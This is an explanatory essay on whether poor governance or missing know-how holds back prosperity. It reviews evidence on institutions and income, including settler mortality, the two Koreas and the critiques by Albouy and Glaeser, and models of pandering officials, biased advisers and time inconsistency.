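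He extends this to institutions in general. *What Makes an Economy Productive and Progressive?* (Nelson, 2006) argues that societies have "very limited ability to design institutions that are effective" and that reform works erratically. Copying a successful institution is also difficult. Nelson writes in *Economic Development From the Perspective of Evolutionary Economic Theory* that countries catching up with richer ones find good management harder to imitate than machines, because even the managers of a successful company may be wrong about why it succeeds. The economist Thráinn Eggertsson complains that most research on institutional change concentrates on power, incentives and physical technology. *Knowledge and Economic Progress* (Eggertsson, 2008) argues that this research should also treat knowledge of how to organize a society as a scarce resource.

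This suggests a different answer to the thought experiment in which every post is filled by an able official who wants what the public wants. These officials would steal less, pander less and use existing knowledge better. But they would know no more than anyone else about how to keep young men out of gangs or make a failing school good. Better incentives would make them try harder but wouldn't give them that knowledge.

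The contrast between governance and technical progress then partly disappears. If a government fails because nobody knows what would work, it needs a discovery, much as a patient with an incurable disease does. A donor who thinks governance is the bottleneck might pay for research on how to govern, including experiments, instead of campaigning for better leaders. But Nelson's theory predicts that such research will be slow, so the bottleneck could last a long time even if everyone wanted to remove it.

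Progress in other fields can make a slow field look worse than it is. *The Uneven Evolution of Human Know-how*, a set of Nelson's lecture slides, predicts that costs will rise in fields that depend on social technologies. Suppose factory workers learn to produce twice as much and wages double throughout the economy. A school that still needs one teacher for every 25 children must now pay twice as much for the same lessons. Taxpayers may conclude that schools have become wasteful, even though they work as well as before.

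Some parts of governing have advanced, though. France introduced a broad value-added tax in 1954, and more than 170 countries now have one. Each firm pays tax on its sales minus the tax it has already paid its suppliers, so it has a reason to demand honest receipts from them. The tax roughly satisfies the three rules: much of what makes it work is in its design, governments can count the revenue, and there is a standard core to improve. Countries with similar tax laws still collect very different shares of what firms owe, as one would expect if running a tax office takes tacit skill.

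Practitioners can also improve a social technology without waiting for a science. Sarewitz describes how nurses treating Covid-19 patients moved the intravenous pumps into the corridor, which let them watch more patients at once with less exposure to the virus.

### When the remedy is known

A lack of know-how can't explain why governments fail to use remedies they already understand. One example is congestion charging, which makes drivers pay to enter a crowded city center. The economist William Vickrey argued for it in the 1950s, Singapore introduced a version in 1975, and London and Stockholm followed in the 2000s. New York's legislature approved a charge in 2019, but the governor halted it in June 2024, weeks before it was due to start, and it began only in January 2025. The city already had the cameras and could copy other cities' rules. Opposition from people who would have to pay the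 charge, and politicians' fear of losing their votes, caused most of the delay.

Climate policy has the same difficulty on a larger scale. Economists have long known how a carbon tax would reduce emissions. But *The Hidden Risks of Energy Innovation*, in Issues in Science and Technology, explains that many people think such policies create losers, especially in the fossil fuel industries, and that each country tries to leave as much of the burden as possible to others. Cheap clean energy would avoid much of this fight, because countries would adopt it for their own benefit. Nelson cites global warming as a problem that badly needs new technology. This is consistent with the political explanation, since better technology can make up for a policy that governments know about but won't adopt.

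In his account of countries trying to catch up, Nelson blames both ignorance and old firms with political connections, which resist changes that would put them out of business. These firms would resist just as hard even if everyone knew what to do.

Someone who thinks know-how is the main problem could reply that winning over opponents is also a skill. Perhaps the governor would have acted sooner if anyone had known how to compensate drivers or persuade them. This is partly true, but if every failure counts as missing know-how, the claim can't be wrong and explains nothing. It is more useful to ask whether people with the power to act have seriously tried. Governments have repeatedly reformed schools with disappointing results, which suggests they don't know how to improve them. Most have never tried a high carbon tax, so the obstacle there seems to be that they don't want one or that their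 voters won't let them.

Even this test can be hard to apply. In 1747 the naval surgeon James Lind gave oranges and lemons to two sailors with scurvy, and they recovered faster than the ten he treated in other ways. The Royal Navy didn't issue lemon juice to its whole fleet until the 1790s, but the officials who seemed to be neglecting the remedy didn't fully understand it. Lind himself did not see how important his result was, and he recommended boiling the juice down to preserve it, which destroys much of the vitamin C. In the nineteenth century the navy replaced lemons with West Indian limes, which contain much less of the vitamin, and scurvy returned on some polar expeditions. So the remedy was neither simple nor well defined, although Nelson considered it both.

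In Stockholm, officials knew how to run a congestion charge, but voters lacked the knowledge to judge whether it was worth paying until they had lived with it. Most residents opposed the charge before the city tried it for seven months in 2006. Traffic fell by about a fifth, and in a referendum that September a narrow majority of the city's voters chose to keep it.

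## Do good institutions cause prosperity?

If poor countries are poor mainly because of their institutions, better governance could make their people much richer without any new invention. Acemoglu puts average income in the richest countries at about 63 times that in the poorest. Richer countries tend to have better institutions. The World Bank's rule of law index, which covers courts, police, property rights and contract enforcement, runs from about −2 to 2. Countries that score one point higher have, on average, about 2.5 times the income per head.

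This pattern doesn't show what causes what. Good courts may make people richer, but rich countries can also afford better courts, and schooling or climate could affect both. To separate these possibilities, economists look for cases where countries ended up with different institutions for reasons unrelated to how rich they were likely to become.

### The two Koreas

The simplest case is Korea. In August 1945 two American officers took about half an hour to choose the line that would divide it. People on both sides shared a language, a culture and centuries of history, and both halves were extremely poor after the Korean War. The North had an early advantage, because Japan had built much of the colony's heavy industry there. The North's government then took over farms and factories and planned the economy, while the South kept private property and markets. South Korea's central bank estimates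 that income per head in the South is now about 30 times that in the North.

Neither culture nor climate can explain a gap like that between two halves of one country. But Korea is only one case, and the comparison can't show which difference mattered most. The two states differed at once in who owned property, whom they traded with, which superpower gave them aid and how much they spent on their armies.

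Another difficulty is that South Korea was a dictatorship for most of the period when it pulled ahead of the North. *Do Institutions Cause Growth?* (Glaeser, La Porta and colleagues, 2004) compares the two countries on a common 1-to-7 measure of how far others can restrain a ruler. Between 1950 and 1980 the North averaged 1.71 and the South 2.16, so hardly anything restrained either government. Yet by 1980 income per head was $1,589 in the South and $768 in the North. Glaeser and his coauthors conclude that the South grew because its dictators chose capitalism, and that its political institutions improved afterwards.

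Part of this dispute is over what counts as an institution. Acemoglu includes secure property rights, whoever decides to protect them. Glaeser and his coauthors say an institution has to constrain the ruler, because a dictator who respects property this year may stop next year. The choice of definition affects whether a poor country should begin with courts and elections that bind its rulers or with sensible economic policy under whatever rulers it has.

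### Using settlers' deaths to study institutions

To study more than one pair of countries, economists can use an *instrumental variable*, a factor that changes the supposed cause and has no other link to the result. The American draft lottery during the Vietnam War is a standard example. Men who volunteer for the army differ from other men, so comparing their later earnings tells us little about the effect of military service. But the lottery drew birthdays at random, so economists could compare men with unlucky birthdays to otherwise similar men with lucky ones.

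Acemoglu, Johnson and Robinson, in *The Colonial Origins of Comparative Development* (2001), used the death rates that European settlers would have faced in different colonies. The three economists shared the 2024 Nobel prize for their work on institutions. Their argument is a chain of causes:

settler mortality → European settlement → early institutions → institutions today → income today

According to Johnson (2024), about 500 of every 1,000 young European men who went to West Africa in the early 1800s died in their first year. In the West Indies, 85 to 130 per 1,000 died each year, and in the northern United States and Canada about 15 did, which was no worse than in Britain. Europeans knew about these risks. When the British government needed somewhere to send convicts, a committee rejected an island in the Gambia River as too deadly even for convicts, and the government sent them to Australia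 instead.

Where few Europeans could live, colonial powers mostly set up *extractive* institutions, which took labor and resources from the population for the benefit of a small group. The Belgian Congo is an extreme example. Where many Europeans settled, they gained more secure property and more say in government. The authorities had tried to rule harshly there too, but settlers could leave for open land, and officials were less willing to use violence against Europeans than against indigenous people. In Australia, former convicts demanded jury trials and elected representatives, and eventually got them. These rights did little for the indigenous people whose land the settlers took.

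After independence, the groups that had gained wealth and power from the old rules used both to keep similar rules in place.

The method requires settler mortality to affect income today only through institutions. Disease could break this condition, since malaria and yellow fever caused most of the settler deaths and malaria is still common in many poor countries. Acemoglu and colleagues reply that local adults had developed immunity. In Bengal and Madras, 11 to 13 of every 1,000 local soldiers in the British army died each year, compared with 70 to 170 of every 1,000 British soldiers there. The local soldiers' death rate was slightly lower than that of British troops in Britain. This is a good answer for adults but a weaker one for young children, who have not yet built up immunity and account for most malaria deaths today. Malaria could still keep a country poor by harming children's health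 and schooling.

### From death rates to incomes

Acemoglu repeats the calculation with recent data in his lecture paper. On average, a colony where settlers died at twice the rate they did in another now scores 0.28 points lower on the rule of law and has about a third less income per head. If mortality affects income only through institutions, the lower score must explain the whole difference in income. The slope on log mortality is −0.61 for log income and −0.41 for the rule of law. Dividing the first by the second gives about 1.5, so one extra point on the index multiplies income by e^1.5, or about 4.5.

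The table shows what a country gains with one extra point on the index, first by simple comparison and then using settler mortality.

| Outcome | Simple comparison | Using settler mortality |
|---|---|---|
| Income per head | 2.5 times as high | 4.5 times as high |
| Productivity | 1.4 times | 1.9 times |
| Share of exports that are advanced products | 1.8 times | 2.3 times |

Productivity here means the output not explained by a country's machinery and its workers' schooling. Advanced products include aircraft, electronics and biotechnology. Both results suggest that institutions affect how well a country uses technology, which may partly explain why poor countries use new inventions less intensively even after those inventions arrive.

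The second column is higher, which is odd because a simple comparison should also pick up any effect of wealth on institutions and so give larger numbers. The usual explanation is that the index measures institutions badly, which makes the simple comparison's numbers too low. But the second column would be too high if settler mortality also lowered incomes in ways unrelated to institutions, for example through disease.

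Acemoglu writes that differences in institutions may account for as much as 51 percent of the variation in income among former colonies. He warns in a footnote that this does not necessarily mean that 51 percent of the variation comes from history. The figure measures how closely income follows the rule of law scores that settler mortality predicts. Those predicted scores are mortality on a different scale, so the figure would be the same even if mortality had affected income entirely through disease. He also thinks that 41 percent of the variation in institutions among former colonies may have colonial roots. In an early version of the 2001 study, Acemoglu and colleagues attributed about three-quarters of the income differences to institutions, although that estimate is not directly comparable with the 51 percent figure.

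### Bad records and similar neighbors

The economist David Albouy argued that the mortality data are too poor to support these estimates. Few settlers went to the deadliest places, so the study relied mostly on records of soldiers. It filled in the rates for about half of the 64 countries from their neighbors. For 16 Latin American countries, it used the death rates of bishops, scaled up to match those of soldiers in Mexico. Some of the soldiers were on campaign, when Albouy expected death rates to be higher. When he kept only the 28 countries whose data he trusted and adjusted for campaigns, settler mortality no longer predicted institutions well enough for the method to work.

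In *Hither Thou Shalt Come, But No Further*, Acemoglu, Johnson and Robinson (2011) agree that epidemics made some of the African mortality rates too high. They cap all rates at 250 deaths per 1,000 a year, the average that a leading nineteenth-century expert gave for soldiers in West Africa. With the cap, the link between mortality and institutions becomes stronger, and it holds even among Albouy's 28 countries. They also find that his result depends heavily on Gambia, whose institutions had a surprisingly good score.

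This reply makes the link hard to dismiss, but the size of the effect remains uncertain. When Acemoglu and his coauthors use the original death rates and allow for each country's continent and latitude, or for malaria, they can rule out an effect of zero but can't put an upper limit on it. Capping the rates narrows the range a lot, so a precise estimate depends on accepting the cap.

A separate problem is that neighboring countries tend to have similar climates, histories and incomes, so 64 countries provide much less evidence than 64 unrelated cases would. Conley and Kelly (2024), in *The Standard Errors of Persistence*, suspect that this is why many studies find such strong links between the distant past and the present. One of their tests replaces the historical factor with random numbers that vary gradually across the map, as real geography does. If the random numbers predict modern outcomes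 about as well, the original result is weak evidence that the historical factor mattered.

Comparing places within one country avoids some of these problems. From 1573 to 1812, Spain forced indigenous communities in parts of Peru and Bolivia to send a seventh of their men to work in silver and mercury mines. In 2010 the economist Melissa Dell compared Peruvian districts just inside and outside the forced-labor area and found that households inside it now consume about 25 percent less. This is good evidence that a bad institution can do harm long after it ends, although the effect is far smaller than the gaps between countries.

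Dell and Benjamin Olken found the opposite in Java, where the Dutch had forced villagers to grow sugar. In their 2020 study, villages near the old sugar factories are now richer and have better roads and schools. So colonial rule also affected later incomes through what the colonizers built, but the settler-mortality method assumes there was no separate route of this kind.

### Schooling and good dictators

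Glaeser and colleagues have a different objection to the settler study. Europeans who moved to a colony brought their laws, but they may also have brought more education and skill (*human capital*) than the people already there had. If human capital made settler colonies rich, settler mortality would still predict income, but the study would wrongly attribute that income to institutions.

They also doubt that the usual scores measure institutions. The 2001 study used a rating of the risk that a government would seize investors' property. In 1984 the Soviet Union was among the ten countries with the best ratings. Between 1982 and 1997 Iran's rating rose from 1 to 9 out of 10, and Libya's and Syria's from 1.5 to 9, though their rulers faced no serious legal limits. The scores for restraints on rulers are also unstable. Haiti's went from 1 to 6, back to 1, up to 7 and down to 3 in little more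 than a decade as governments changed, which is faster than lasting rules change. These scores seem to record what rulers have recently done, so a dictator who happens to leave property alone can score as well as a government that the law prevents from seizing it.

Glaeser and his coauthors found that a country's level of schooling at the start of a period predicted its later growth, but restraints on its ruler did not. Nearly all the countries that were poor in 1960 had dictators, and some grew quickly while others stagnated. The researchers recommend that poor countries focus on education and good economic policy, and expect political institutions to improve later.

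Acemoglu, Gallego and Robinson (2014), in *Institutions, Human Capital and Development*, answer the point about human capital. They argue from historical records that Europeans in the extractive colonies of Latin America were, if anything, better educated on average than those who settled North America. The United States later became better educated than Peru because its institutions supported schools for most children.

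They also question the size of the schooling effect. In simple comparisons between countries, an extra year of average schooling goes with 25 to 35 percent more income. But studies of individual workers find that a year of school raises earnings by only 6 to 10 percent, and there is little evidence that it raises other people's earnings enough to explain the difference. So the comparisons between countries probably include the effect of something besides schooling. To test this, they use an instrumental variable for schooling too, based on where Protestant missionaries worked in the early twentieth century. The missionaries founded schools so that people could read the Bible. When they account for both schooling and institutions in this way, the effect of schooling often falls to about 6 to 10 percent, while the effect of institutions stays large.

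This method has a weakness too, because missionaries may have changed more than schools. The sociologist Robert Woodberry has argued that they also helped spread democracy. But in *Thinking About Technology and Institutions* (2003), the economic historian Joel Mokyr gives an independent reason to doubt that skill is what poor countries lack most. If it were, he argues, skilled people would earn a lot there, and German engineers would be moving to Zimbabwe. Instead, engineers and doctors leave poor countries for rich ones. Mokyr adds that skilled people may be worth more when they work near other skilled people, so a shortage of skill could still be part of the problem.

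South Korea, Taiwan and China all grew fast under governments that faced few formal restraints, so a country can clearly start growing without democracy. But growth varies hugely under dictators, and a country can't know in advance whether its dictator will resemble South Korea's or North Korea's. That variation is a reason to want restraints as well as a reason to doubt they are necessary. Democracy also seems to help on average. In 2019 Acemoglu, Robinson and two colleagues estimated that becoming a democracy raises a country's income per head by about 20 percent over the long run. That gain is substantial but tiny compared with the income gap between the Koreas. Secure property, open trade and a government that wants growth probably explain much more of that gap than elections do.

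### Why rulers may prefer a poorer country

If better institutions can make a country several times richer, it is strange that so many countries keep bad ones. Acemoglu offers an explanation in his lecture paper. He imagines a society where a rich group holds power and a poor group doesn't. A given set of institutions and technologies allows only some combinations of welfare for the two groups. He draws the best of these as a curve, the *utility-technology possibilities frontier*, where "utility" means how well off someone is.

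Institutions affect both where the curve lies and where a society sits on it. Secure property and the freedom to try new methods encourage people to invest and invent, which moves the curve outward, so both groups could be better off. Unions, taxes and the choice of which machines to develop move society along the curve, in favor of one group or the other. For example, a machine that replaces unskilled workers mostly benefits its owners, while one that makes those workers more productive can raise their wages. Acemoglu applies the same diagram to colonial rule, the spread of factories and AI.

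But a change that moves the curve outward often also moves society along it, to a point where the people in power get a smaller share. Suppose a new industry would raise a country's total income from 15 to 24 a year.

| What happens | Rulers | Everyone else | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rulers block the industry | 10 | 5 | 15 |
| Rulers allow it and keep power | 12 | 12 | 24 |
| Rulers allow it and lose power | 4 | 20 | 24 |

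Suppose also that after the first year there is a 50 percent chance that the people who grew rich from the industry take power for good, and that the rulers value income next year at 95 percent of income this year. Allowing the industry is then worth as much to them as a steady income of

12 − 0.95 × 0.5 × (12 − 4) = 8.2

The rulers get 10 by blocking the industry, so they block it, and the country gives up more than a third of what it could have earned. They would allow the industry only if the chance of losing power were below about 26 percent. Patience makes the problem worse, because patient rulers give more weight to the years they might spend out of power.

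Both sides would gain if the rulers allowed the industry in return for a guaranteed income of 11. But once the new group held power, nobody could force it to keep paying. Rulers who are certain to stay in power may also block an industry if it would ruin their own businesses and they cannot tax the new ones.

The Habsburg and Russian empires resisted railways and factories in the early nineteenth century because their rulers feared revolution. Friedrich von Gentz, a senior Habsburg official, said openly that the government did not want ordinary people to become prosperous and independent, because then it could not rule them. In South Africa, Black farmers were doing well in the later nineteenth century until colonists took much of their land, because they disliked the competition and wanted cheap labor for their own farms and mines.

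Too much power can also make rulers poorer. In a numerical version of the model, rulers do best when they take half of what workers earn. If nothing stops them from taking more, workers put in so little effort that both groups are worse off. A constitution that limits what rulers can take may therefore benefit the rulers too.

The frontier explains how bad institutions can last, but it doesn't measure how often they do, and Acemoglu calls the framework embryonic. It does raise a difficulty for scoring technology and governance separately. If rulers decide which technologies a country may use, a poor technology score may result from bad governance.

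### Growth before and after 1750

Technology also shapes institutions. Mokyr, who shared the 2025 Nobel prize for his work on technology and growth, describes how ships, railways and the telegraph made large markets possible and led people to create financial institutions to serve those markets. New weapons changed the balance of power between governments and their subjects, which helped build the centralized states that now enforce most economic rules.

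In Mokyr's account, three obstacles repeatedly ended growth until about 1750. One was population growth. When incomes rose, fewer people died of hunger and disease, so the same farmland eventually had to feed more people and incomes fell again. Another was political. When a town or region grew rich, it attracted tax collectors, invaders and guilds seeking monopolies, and these eventually took or destroyed much of what it had gained. Northern Italy and the Low Countries both suffered this.

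The last obstacle was ignorance. People bred animals without genetics and made iron without metallurgy. Because nobody understood why a new method worked, people improved it by trial and error until they ran out of things to try. Printing, mining and shipbuilding all advanced quickly in the fifteenth and early sixteenth centuries and then changed little for a long time. Better courts could not have removed this limit directly. In the seventeenth century the Dutch Republic had some of the best institutions in the world and became very rich for the time, mostly through trade, but its growth slowed in the eighteenth.

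All three obstacles weakened after 1750. In the countries that industrialized, people eventually chose to have fewer children as they grew richer. Science began to explain why techniques worked, and new machines and instruments helped scientists. Steam engines were running long before anyone understood them well, and the effort to understand them led to thermodynamics, which engineers used to build better ones. Meanwhile, several European states limited their own power to tax, abolished guilds and protected inventors from people who wanted to stop them. These changes happened together and helped each other, so nobody can say how much of modern growth each caused. Mokyr's history fits the idea that technology and governance are complements better than the idea that one of them is a permanent bottleneck.

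### Catching up and moving ahead

The settler-mortality studies compare countries that can all use the same inventions, so they are much stronger evidence about why some countries lag behind others than about what limits the leading countries.

Better institutions could make a country that is far behind much richer. Acemoglu, Johnson and Robinson calculated in 2001 that giving Nigeria institutions as good as Chile's could eventually raise its income as much as sevenfold. At 2 percent a year, the long-run American rate, that much growth takes nearly a century. Even if the true gain were half as large, few inventions could do as much for Nigeria as quickly. But such a large gain is possible only because other countries have already developed the power stations, medicines and machines that Nigeria would use more widely.

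Denmark can't catch up in the same way, because no country has institutions that are far better than its own. We can't use the estimates to predict how much richer Danes would be under a form of government that nobody has tried. Denmark can still waste technology, for example through bad housing rules, but its long-run income depends mostly on new ideas from around the world. Institutions affect how many of those ideas appear, as they did in eighteenth-century Britain. If Nigeria became richer, many more Nigerians could do research, which would also advance the technical frontier, though we can't tell how far from the data on settlers.

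The evidence that governance is the bottleneck is fairly strong for poor countries and thin for rich ones. Even for poor countries, it doesn't show what to change, because these studies group courts, property rights, schools and limits on power together as "institutions" and can't separate their effects. Switzerland, Japan and the United States have all grown rich with quite different institutions. Nunn and Valencia Caicedo (2024), assessing the work after the Nobel prize, think it unclear whether good institutions look the same everywhere. They suspect that local customs and beliefs help decide which ones work, in which case Chile's laws might not produce the same results in Nigeria.

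## What capable, well-meaning officials would do under bad incentives

Comparing countries can't show whether good government comes mainly from good rules or good officials, because countries with sound courts tend to have able judges too. The thought experiment separates the two by assumption. It fills every post overnight with able officials who share the public's goals, but leaves elections, lobbies and promotion rules unchanged.

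### Rules and players

In *Federalist, no. 51*, published in February 1788, James Madison argued that a constitution should not depend on good motives. "If men were angels, no government would be necessary," he wrote, and if angels governed, nobody would need to control them. Since ordinary people govern other people, he wanted the officials in each branch to have the means and a personal motive to resist the other branches. He considered elections the main control on government but thought experience had shown they weren't enough.

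Madison still cared who held office. In *Federalist, no. 57*, he wrote that a constitution should first find rulers with wisdom and virtue, and then take precautions to keep them virtuous. He expected voters to choose people of some merit, and frequent elections to remind those people that their power would end.

The economist James Buchanan, a founder of the public choice school, agreed with Madison on the need for precautions but gave up on the search for virtuous rulers. Brennan and Buchanan (1985) wrote in *The Reason of Rules* that "good games depend on good rules more than they depend on good players." In a 1989 passage that the economist Timothy Besley quotes in *Paying Politicians*, Buchanan wrote that improving politics means reforming its rules rather than looking to "morally superior agents."

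They had a practical reason for this. Citizens who will never agree on a favorite politician may agree on a rule that will last for decades, because they can't tell whom it will help, just as poker players can agree on the rules before anyone has seen the cards. Public choice economists also assume that people have the same motives in politics as in business. Econlib, an economics website, calls this principle *behavioral symmetry* and lists it among the school's essentials.

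But somebody has to improve the rules. Everyone benefits from a better constitution, so a purely selfish person would leave the work of designing it and arguing for it to others. Brennan and Buchanan admit this in their last chapter. Their program has to assume that people place some value on the public good, at least when they are choosing general rules and have little of their own at stake. Brennan later moved further from the assumption of selfishness. Boettke and Coyne (2009) report in *Best case, worst case, and the golden mean in political economy* that he came to see the desire for esteem as a powerful motive in politics.

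In *Principled Agents* (2006), Besley accepts that rules and incentives matter but argues that selection matters too. Some people are more public-spirited or more competent than others, and a country can design its politics so that more of them reach office. *Political Selection* (Besley, 2005) notes that a committed leader was behind nearly every major economic change of the past 200 years. This evidence is weaker than it sounds, because people tend to credit a change to whoever held power at the time. A better argument for Besley's view is that formal models of politics, including the one below, give different results when their officials have different aims.

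### Two decisions and an election

*The Politician and the Judge* (Maskin and Tirole, 2004) presents a model in which an official can share all the public's aims and still fail the public. In each of two periods, an official must choose between two actions, only one of which is right. Voters don't know which one that is, but they think one action, the popular one, is right with probability *p*, which is at least a half.

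An official knows which action is right. With probability *q* she is congruent, meaning she prefers that action, and otherwise she prefers the wrong one. Maskin and Tirole call this probability π. After the first of two periods, voters can reelect her or replace her with someone from the same pool of candidates. In the second period she faces no further election, so she does what she prefers.

Suppose a congruent official learns in the first period that the unpopular action is right. If she takes it, she gets *G*, the satisfaction of making a decision she believes in, but she loses the election. If she takes the popular action, she gets nothing now but stays in office. She will then get *G* from the second decision, plus *R*, the value she places on holding office for its own sake. Because this comes later, she multiplies it by a discount factor β. As the slides for Maskin (2010), in *How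 Accountable Should Public Officials Be?*, set out, she panders if

β(G + R) > G

With *G* = 10, *R* = 5 and β = 0.9, the left side is 13.5, so she panders. An official with bad aims who prefers the unpopular action makes the same comparison. So when officials strongly want office, they all take the popular action, and voters learn nothing about any of them.

Suppose a few officials don't care about reelection and simply do what they prefer. Since the popular action is more likely to be right, those who choose it are more likely to share the voters' goals. This gives voters a slight reason to prefer officials who take the popular action, even though most take it only to please them and it reveals almost nothing about an official. That slight preference is enough to make every official who wants reelection pander.

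The expected number of right decisions, out of two, is therefore *p* + *q* with elections, 2*p* if voters decide both questions by referendum, and 2*q* if the official has tenure and never faces voters. Elections fall halfway between the other two, so they are never the best system in this version of the model.

The table uses *p* = 0.6 and *q* = 0.5. The first column shows the results of the formulas. The second shows the results if every official is congruent but voters still believe that only half are.

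| Who decides | Half of officials are congruent | All officials are congruent |
|---|---|---|
| Voters, by referendum | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| Officials who face an election | 1.1 | 1.6 |
| Officials with tenure | 1.0 | 2.0 |

The second column extends Maskin and Tirole's model to a case they don't consider. It follows from their result because an official's choice in the first period depends on what she wants and how she expects voters to respond, and their response depends on what they believe about officials in general. She still takes the popular action first, which is right 60 percent of the time, and then makes the right decision once she no longer faces reelection.

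Better officials alone add 0.5 right decisions. Tenure alone subtracts 0.1, because it protects bad officials as well as good ones. The two together add 0.9, more than twice the sum of their separate effects, so good officials and the freedom to use their judgment are complements. A country that tried tenure before it had good officials would correctly conclude that tenure does harm there.

This result depends on the voters' mistaken belief. If they knew every official was congruent, they would have no reason to punish one for an unpopular choice, and she would have no reason to pander. Madison was right that angels would need no controls, but voters who can't tell that their officials are angels will keep the controls, which will make those officials behave worse.

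### How much a good official wants the job

Someone might object that truly well-meaning people wouldn't care so much about staying in office, which in the model would reduce their incentive to pander. If *R* is zero, the left side of the inequality is at most *G*, so an official who cares only about making the right decisions won't pander when both decisions are equally important.

Real decisions vary in importance, though. Suppose this year's question is worth only 5 to her and next year's is worth 10. Even if she doesn't value office for its own sake, she compares 5 now with 0.9 × 10 = 9 later, so she gives way on the small question to stay in office for the large one. By the same logic, Maskin and Tirole conclude that officials are least likely to pander on the gravest matters, such as whether to go to war. So good officials may be less reliable on the thousands of ordinary decisions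 that come before a crisis than in the crisis itself.

These officials also want to make the right decisions *themselves*. A more selfless official would be happy for a successor to make them, and would give in to the bad incentives only if she feared her successor. In the thought experiment, all her rivals are as good as she is, but she may not know that any better than the voters do.

*The Unelected Hand?* (Lodato, Mavridis and Vaccari, 2024) models politicians who worry about looking corrupt. Good politicians want what voters want, while bad ones profit from a policy that suits some elite. When a policy that elites like, such as a lower corporate tax, is also best for voters, a good politician may pander by avoiding it. Good civil servants sometimes go along with this to keep a good politician in office. If civil servants have enough power to change policy, good politicians stop pandering.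 But bad civil servants gain that power too, so a moderate amount can be best for voters.

### What voters find out in time

Pandering depends on voters not learning the result until after they vote. Suppose voters find out before the election, with probability *f*, whether an official's first decision was right, and then reelect her only if it was. Suppose also that doing the right thing now is worth 1 to her and another term is worth 2. When the popular action is wrong, taking it gets her reelected only if voters don't find out, which is worth 2(1 − *f*). Doing the right thing gives her 1 immediately and gets her reelected only if voters do find out, for a total of 1 + 2*f*. She is better off doing the right thing whenever *f* is above one quarter.

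So voters need only a moderate chance of finding out. If *f* is above a quarter and every official is congruent, elections produce 2.0 right decisions, as many as tenure. If *f* is above a half, even officials with bad aims do the right thing in the first period. With half of officials congruent, elections then produce 1 + *q* = 1.5 right decisions, better than anything in the first column of the table. Maskin and Tirole warn that part of this result depends on having only two periods. In a version with endless generations of officials, those with bad aims would behave well only some of the time.

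Feedback is fast for some public services and slow for others. Residents know by morning whether the city has cleared the snow, but they may wait 30 years to learn whether it set aside enough for pensions and may never learn whether it stockpiled the right number of masks. Good officials would therefore clear the snow well but neglect many of the things that matter most to a good future.

Governments can speed up feedback on their policies. Maskin and Tirole mention independent audit offices, and suggest that auditors should not be elected because they might pander too. Stockholm let voters experience its congestion charge in a trial before the referendum. Faster feedback also changes who wants to be an official, because it makes office more rewarding for people who share the public's interests and less rewarding for others.

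Good incentives have a drawback, however, because voters can't identify bad officials who behave well to keep their jobs. Besley argues that higher pay gives politicians more to lose, but can make the worst ones harder to replace with better people because it improves their behavior.

Some other effects of elections in the model depend little on officials' aims. An official who intends to pander has reason to commission polls, but none to spend time or money finding out which action is right. Many of the thought experiment's capable officials would therefore leave their ability unused. Maskin and Tirole conclude that technical decisions suit officials with tenure. They also consider decisions where a minority would lose more than the majority would gain. Even a fair-minded official who knows this sides with the majority until the election is over if she wants office strongly enough.

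Binding campaign promises can make pandering worse. If candidates want office badly enough, they all promise the popular action, so they pander in the second period too. By the same arithmetic as in the table, perfectly congruent officials would then get only 1.2 decisions right, no more than a referendum would.

The model leaves out persuasion, which is a large part of politics. A real official can explain why the unpopular choice is right, and voters may believe her if she has been right before. No real country has officials who are all congruent, or can be sure they would stay that way, so the 2.0 in the table is not a case for abolishing elections. The model does establish that replacing the officials need not end pandering. Maskin and Tirole cite some evidence that elected judges and regulators behave differently from appointed ones.

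### Honest advisers who don't tell the truth

The advisers officials depend on can have a similar problem, even without facing elections. In 2001 the economist Stephen Morris analyzed an adviser who knows more than a decision maker and shares the decision maker's goals. The decision maker suspects that she might be biased. As Maskin and Tirole summarize the result, she may hold back the truth if telling it would make her look biased, for example racist.

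Suppose a minister asks an adviser whether to approve a chemical plant. Half of all advisers are honest, and they find half of such plants safe. The other half secretly work for the industry and always recommend approval. If the honest advisers tell the truth, then out of every 100 advisers, 25 honest ones and 50 dishonest ones recommend approval. An adviser who recommends approval therefore has only a one-in-three chance of being honest, while one who recommends rejection is certainly honest.

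An honest adviser who has found a plant to be safe may still advise rejecting it if calling it safe would damage her reputation and she expects a more important decision next year. She may care about her reputation only because she wants the minister to listen to her then. Morris showed that when reputation matters enough, the adviser's words carry no information.

Replacing all the biased advisers with honest ones wouldn't solve the problem until ministers knew the advisers were honest. An adviser's good record would help if the minister could check whether the plants the adviser approved turned out to be safe, but this feedback is slow for any harm that takes decades to appear.

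### Governments that are too kind to keep their word

Pandering and shaded advice both arise because someone doubts the official's motives. In 1977 the economists Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott described a failure that occurs even when nobody doubts those motives. Their planner has aims that everyone shares, understands the effects of each policy and always chooses the best one available at the time. The results are still worse than they could be, because people anticipate what the planner will do.

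One of their examples is building on a flood plain. Suppose a group of houses there would be worth $20 million more to their owners than the same houses on a nearby hill. A levee would cost taxpayers $50 million, and without it floods would do $80 million of damage. The houses should go on the hill. But once people have built them on the flood plain, a government that cares about its citizens will build the levee, which costs less than the flood damage. Buyers can foresee this, so they build on the flood plain, and the country ends up $30 million worse off than if they had built on the hill.

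If everyone believed the government would let the houses flood, no one would build them, and the government would never have to follow through. The thought experiment's kind officials might therefore do worse than less compassionate ones, because people expect them to help. They could try to earn a reputation for refusing, but they would first have to abandon families whose houses flooded.

Kydland and Prescott thought policymakers should follow fixed rules instead of choosing the best policy each time. A law against building on the flood plain would work if later governments didn't grant exceptions. Their best-known case is inflation. A central bank that promises low inflation is tempted to allow a little more once workers have agreed to their wages, because that would create jobs for a while. Workers come to expect this and ask for higher wages, so the country gets more inflation without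 the extra jobs.

Maskin and Tirole point to a line of research, beginning with Kenneth Rogoff in 1985, that recommends an independent central banker whose preferences differ from the public's. Someone who dislikes inflation more than most people do can credibly promise to keep it low. Selection matters a great deal in this case, even though the best official doesn't share the public's preferences.

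### Mistakes that show and mistakes that don't

A drug regulator can approve a drug that turns out to be dangerous, or delay one that would have saved lives. A May 2026 Econlib essay describes how differently the public treats these mistakes. A dangerous drug has identifiable victims, and their stories lead to headlines and hearings in Congress. People who die waiting for a drug seldom know it exists, and their families blame the disease. The essay concludes that reviewers protect themselves by asking for more studies, and that hiring better people wouldn't change this.

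The essay offers an argument without data, but other evidence supports part of it. American regulators conventionally require trials in which a useless drug would have no more than a 2.5 percent chance of appearing to work. In 2019 Leah Isakov, Andrew Lo and Vahid Montazerhodjat compared the harm to patients from approving useless drugs with the harm from rejecting effective ones. They found this standard far too strict for the deadliest diseases, such as pancreatic cancer, where a limit of roughly 25 percent would serve patients better. It was not too strict for every disease, so the regulators' caution seems misdirected more than simply excessive.

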